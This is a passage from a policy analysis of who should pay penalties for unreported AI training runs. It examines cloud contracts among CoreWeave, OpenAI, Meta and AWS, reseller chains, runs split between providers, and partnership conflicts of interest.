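CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has published redacted contracts with two of its largest customers, OpenAI and Meta. The terms of these two *Master Services Agreements* differ from each other and from the standard terms that AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offers to everyone.

| Subject | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta | AWS standard terms |
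|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Only statistics about CoreWeave's own performance, including capacity utilization | CoreWeave may monitor the customer's use and compile statistics | AWS may access content only to run the service or comply with the law |
| Suspension | Only for listed reasons, such as a binding government demand | Includes emergency maintenance, security and government demands | Includes any use that could expose AWS to liability |
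| Resale | Only if both agree | Only with CoreWeave's written approval | Prohibited |
| Customer's indemnity | No cap for unlawful use; full scope redacted | Scope redacted; excludes claims to the extent that CoreWeave's own breach caused them | Third-party claims over the customer's violations of law; no cap |

None of these contracts clearly settles who would pay the penalty for a missing training report. All three indemnities concern claims by third parties. A government seeking a penalty is arguably a third party, but a customer's lawyers could argue that the indemnities cover only private lawsuits. The OpenAI contract counts fines owed to a government agency as direct damages, which helps CoreWeave, although the fines appear in a list that is mostly about data breaches.

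The Meta contract's exclusion could matter more. If CoreWeave had its own duty to report and ignored it, Meta could argue that CoreWeave had broken its promise to comply with the law and should pay the penalty itself. If CoreWeave were liable only because Meta hadn't filed, CoreWeave would have a better claim to reimbursement from Meta. So the choice between separate duties and shared liability could change who pays, even under a contract that never mentions training reports.

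In September 2025, AWS added wording about legal limits to its indemnity and liability clauses, and the indemnity now applies only "to the extent permitted by applicable law". A statute banning indemnities for reporting penalties would therefore override the indemnity without AWS having to rewrite the contract.

The contract with OpenAI also restricts what CoreWeave can do to protect itself. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to examine OpenAI's data for legal requirements, and its statistics must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information. It may disclose information when the law requires it, so it could file a mandatory report, but a voluntary tip would probably breach the contract. If a law made CoreWeave liable for OpenAI's missing report without requiring CoreWeave to check or report anything, CoreWeave could face a large risk with no clear right to investigate.

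In theory, bargaining power should affect only the price. A powerful customer would still let the provider make a useful check, in exchange for a discount. But most customers never negotiate. A startup that clicks "accept" gives AWS an uncapped indemnity and lets it suspend the account over possible liability. OpenAI could negotiate with CoreWeave because it was buying so much. CoreWeave (2025) announced that their deal was worth up to $11.9 billion. If a new law made providers liable, AWS could change its standard terms for everyone, while CoreWeave would have to persuade OpenAI to amend their contract.

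### Resellers

Suppose the developer in the $100 million example rents through a reseller that has $5 million. If all three companies are jointly and severally liable, the developer pays $20 million, the reseller $5 million and the provider $75 million. With fixed shares of 70, 15 and 15 percent, they pay $20 million, $5 million and $15 million, so the government collects $40 million. Adding a poor company to the chain reduces what the government collects under fixed shares but not under joint and several liability, as long as the provider can pay.

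If liability stopped at the reseller, which holds the developer's account, the provider would have a reason to sell through tiny resellers that could never pay a penalty. Making the provider liable for any penalty its reseller can't pay would remove that advantage and encourage the provider to choose resellers with money and decent records.

AWS's standard terms already make a customer responsible for anything it lets its own users do, and require it to suspend a user immediately if it learns that the user has caused a breach. Those terms prohibit resale, so a reseller would need a different contract, but a provider could include the same clause in it. The provider could then recover its penalty from the reseller, at least up to the reseller's $5 million.

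One company in a supply chain may know something the others don't. Under the November 2026 export rule, products with little American content lose an exemption when there is knowledge of a prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain", as Morrison Foerster puts it. A training law that treated a reseller's knowledge as the provider's would encourage the provider to ask questions, but it could also penalize the provider for something the reseller had concealed. A fairer rule would require the reseller to report the developer's name and the provider to report the chips, as the 2024 proposal partly did for foreign resellers.

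The provider's and reseller's reports need the same reference number. Otherwise, if the provider reports renting 20,000 chips to the reseller and the reseller reports renting the same chips to the developer, an official would count 40,000.

### Two providers below the threshold

A developer rents 20,000 H100s from each of two cloud providers for 90 days and uses all of them to train one model. At 40 percent of peak speed, each provider hosts about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and the total is about 1.2 × 10^26. The developer must report the run, but if each provider must report only runs above 10^26 operations on its own machines, neither has broken the rule.

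Joint and several liability could reach both providers. If each is strictly liable for the developer's missing report and the developer pays $20 million, the government can collect the other $80 million from either provider. Contribution between the providers would normally leave each paying $40 million. If one has only $10 million, the other pays $70 million, even though it hosted only half the run and couldn't have measured the rest. A law could cap each provider's payment at $40 million, based on its share of the chip-hours, but the government would then recover only $70 million in total when one provider can't pay its full share.

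Matched reports handle this case better. If providers must report any rental capable of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the level in the earlier model clause, both rentals qualify, and neither provider has to know about the other. The government adds the two rentals together, gets 86.4 million chip-hours, and asks the developer to account for them.

Large developers commonly use several providers. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's computers and agreed in April 2026 to rent from CoreWeave too, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). In August it signed a $45 billion computing agreement with Nscale, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. If every provider were liable for all of such a customer's reporting, each would have a reason to demand details of its competitors' contracts.

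### Providers that own, or compete with, their customers

The largest cloud companies also develop AI models. If Google trains a model on its own computers, it has both reporting duties, and two matching reports from Google prove little. It should face one penalty for one missing report because one company made the decision. If the cloud business and the AI laboratory are separate subsidiaries, the law should treat them as one company for this purpose. Otherwise, the group could shift the blame to whichever subsidiary had less money.

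Dividing the penalty is harder when the cloud provider owns part of the developer. The Federal Trade Commission staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. The cloud companies received significant equity and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted and exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

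A provider that owns 10 percent of a developer loses about $10 million in the value of its stake when the developer pays a $100 million penalty, and it may also lose future rental income. It therefore has more reason to overlook a missing report than a provider with no stake. It may also find it harder to claim ignorance. The FTC study found that partners could share performance data and, in some cases, place engineers in each other's companies. A law could bar such a provider from relying on its customer's certification, or require an outside auditor to compare the certification with what the provider's own staff know.

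The customer can also own part of the provider. Under its 2025 deal with CoreWeave, OpenAI was to receive $350 million of the company's stock, and CoreWeave now also hosts OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A minority shareholder wouldn't normally see reports about other customers, so the danger is probably small, but Anthropic might still want the law to forbid sharing them.

A cloud company has a more direct interest in reports about developers whose models compete with its own. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report training dates and practices, and a provider collecting them could have learned a foreign competitor's plans months before a release. The FTC study warns that cloud companies could use their partners' information to build competing products. The study covers three partnerships as they stood around the end of 2024, so the terms may have changed, but the conflict of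 interest doesn't depend on a partnership.

The developer should send its plans straight to the government, and the provider should report only chips, hours and the customer's name, so that the provider learns nothing new from the reporting system. Setting the reporting threshold at a fixed number of chip-hours would also keep the provider from reporting every doubtful run by a competitor while ignoring its own partner's.

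### Two penalties, or no report

Developers and providers may object that two penalties for one unreported run are double punishment. The objection is sound if the provider had no duty of its own. If the provider owes $100 million only because the developer failed to file, and the developer also owes $100 million, the government could collect $200 million for one missing document. Joint and several liability prevents this by letting the government collect the penalty only once.

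If the developer and the cloud provider have separate duties to report, each can avoid its own penalty by filing, so penalizing both isn't unfair in itself. But the two penalties can still be too large in total. If lawmakers think $100 million is the right deterrent for a missing report, they should base the provider's penalty on what its report would have added, rather than copy the developer's figure. They should also either penalize the provider separately or make it liable for the developer's penalty, but not both. Otherwise, the provider might pay $30 million for failing to file its own report and then $80 million for the developer's failure.

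The opposite danger is that each company leaves the report to the other. Suppose one report satisfies the law for both, filing costs a company $20,000 including staff time and the customer's annoyance, and the company expects to lose $9 million if nobody files. Not filing makes financial sense only if the company is more than 99.8 percent sure that the other will file. Few companies would take that risk deliberately. They are more likely to miss the report through an honest misunderstanding, for example when a salesperson hears "our lawyers are dealing with it" and assumes that the report has been filed.

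The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 offered one way to divide a duty between a cloud provider and its customer. If the customer might export a trained model, the provider was to ask about the customer's plans, then either apply for any necessary license or tell the customer of its obligation to apply. Commerce removed the rule's controls on model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, but a training law could reuse the idea. The provider would tell the developer in writing that a report may be due, and the developer would send back the government's receipt number. Without that number, the provider couldn't assume the developer had filed.
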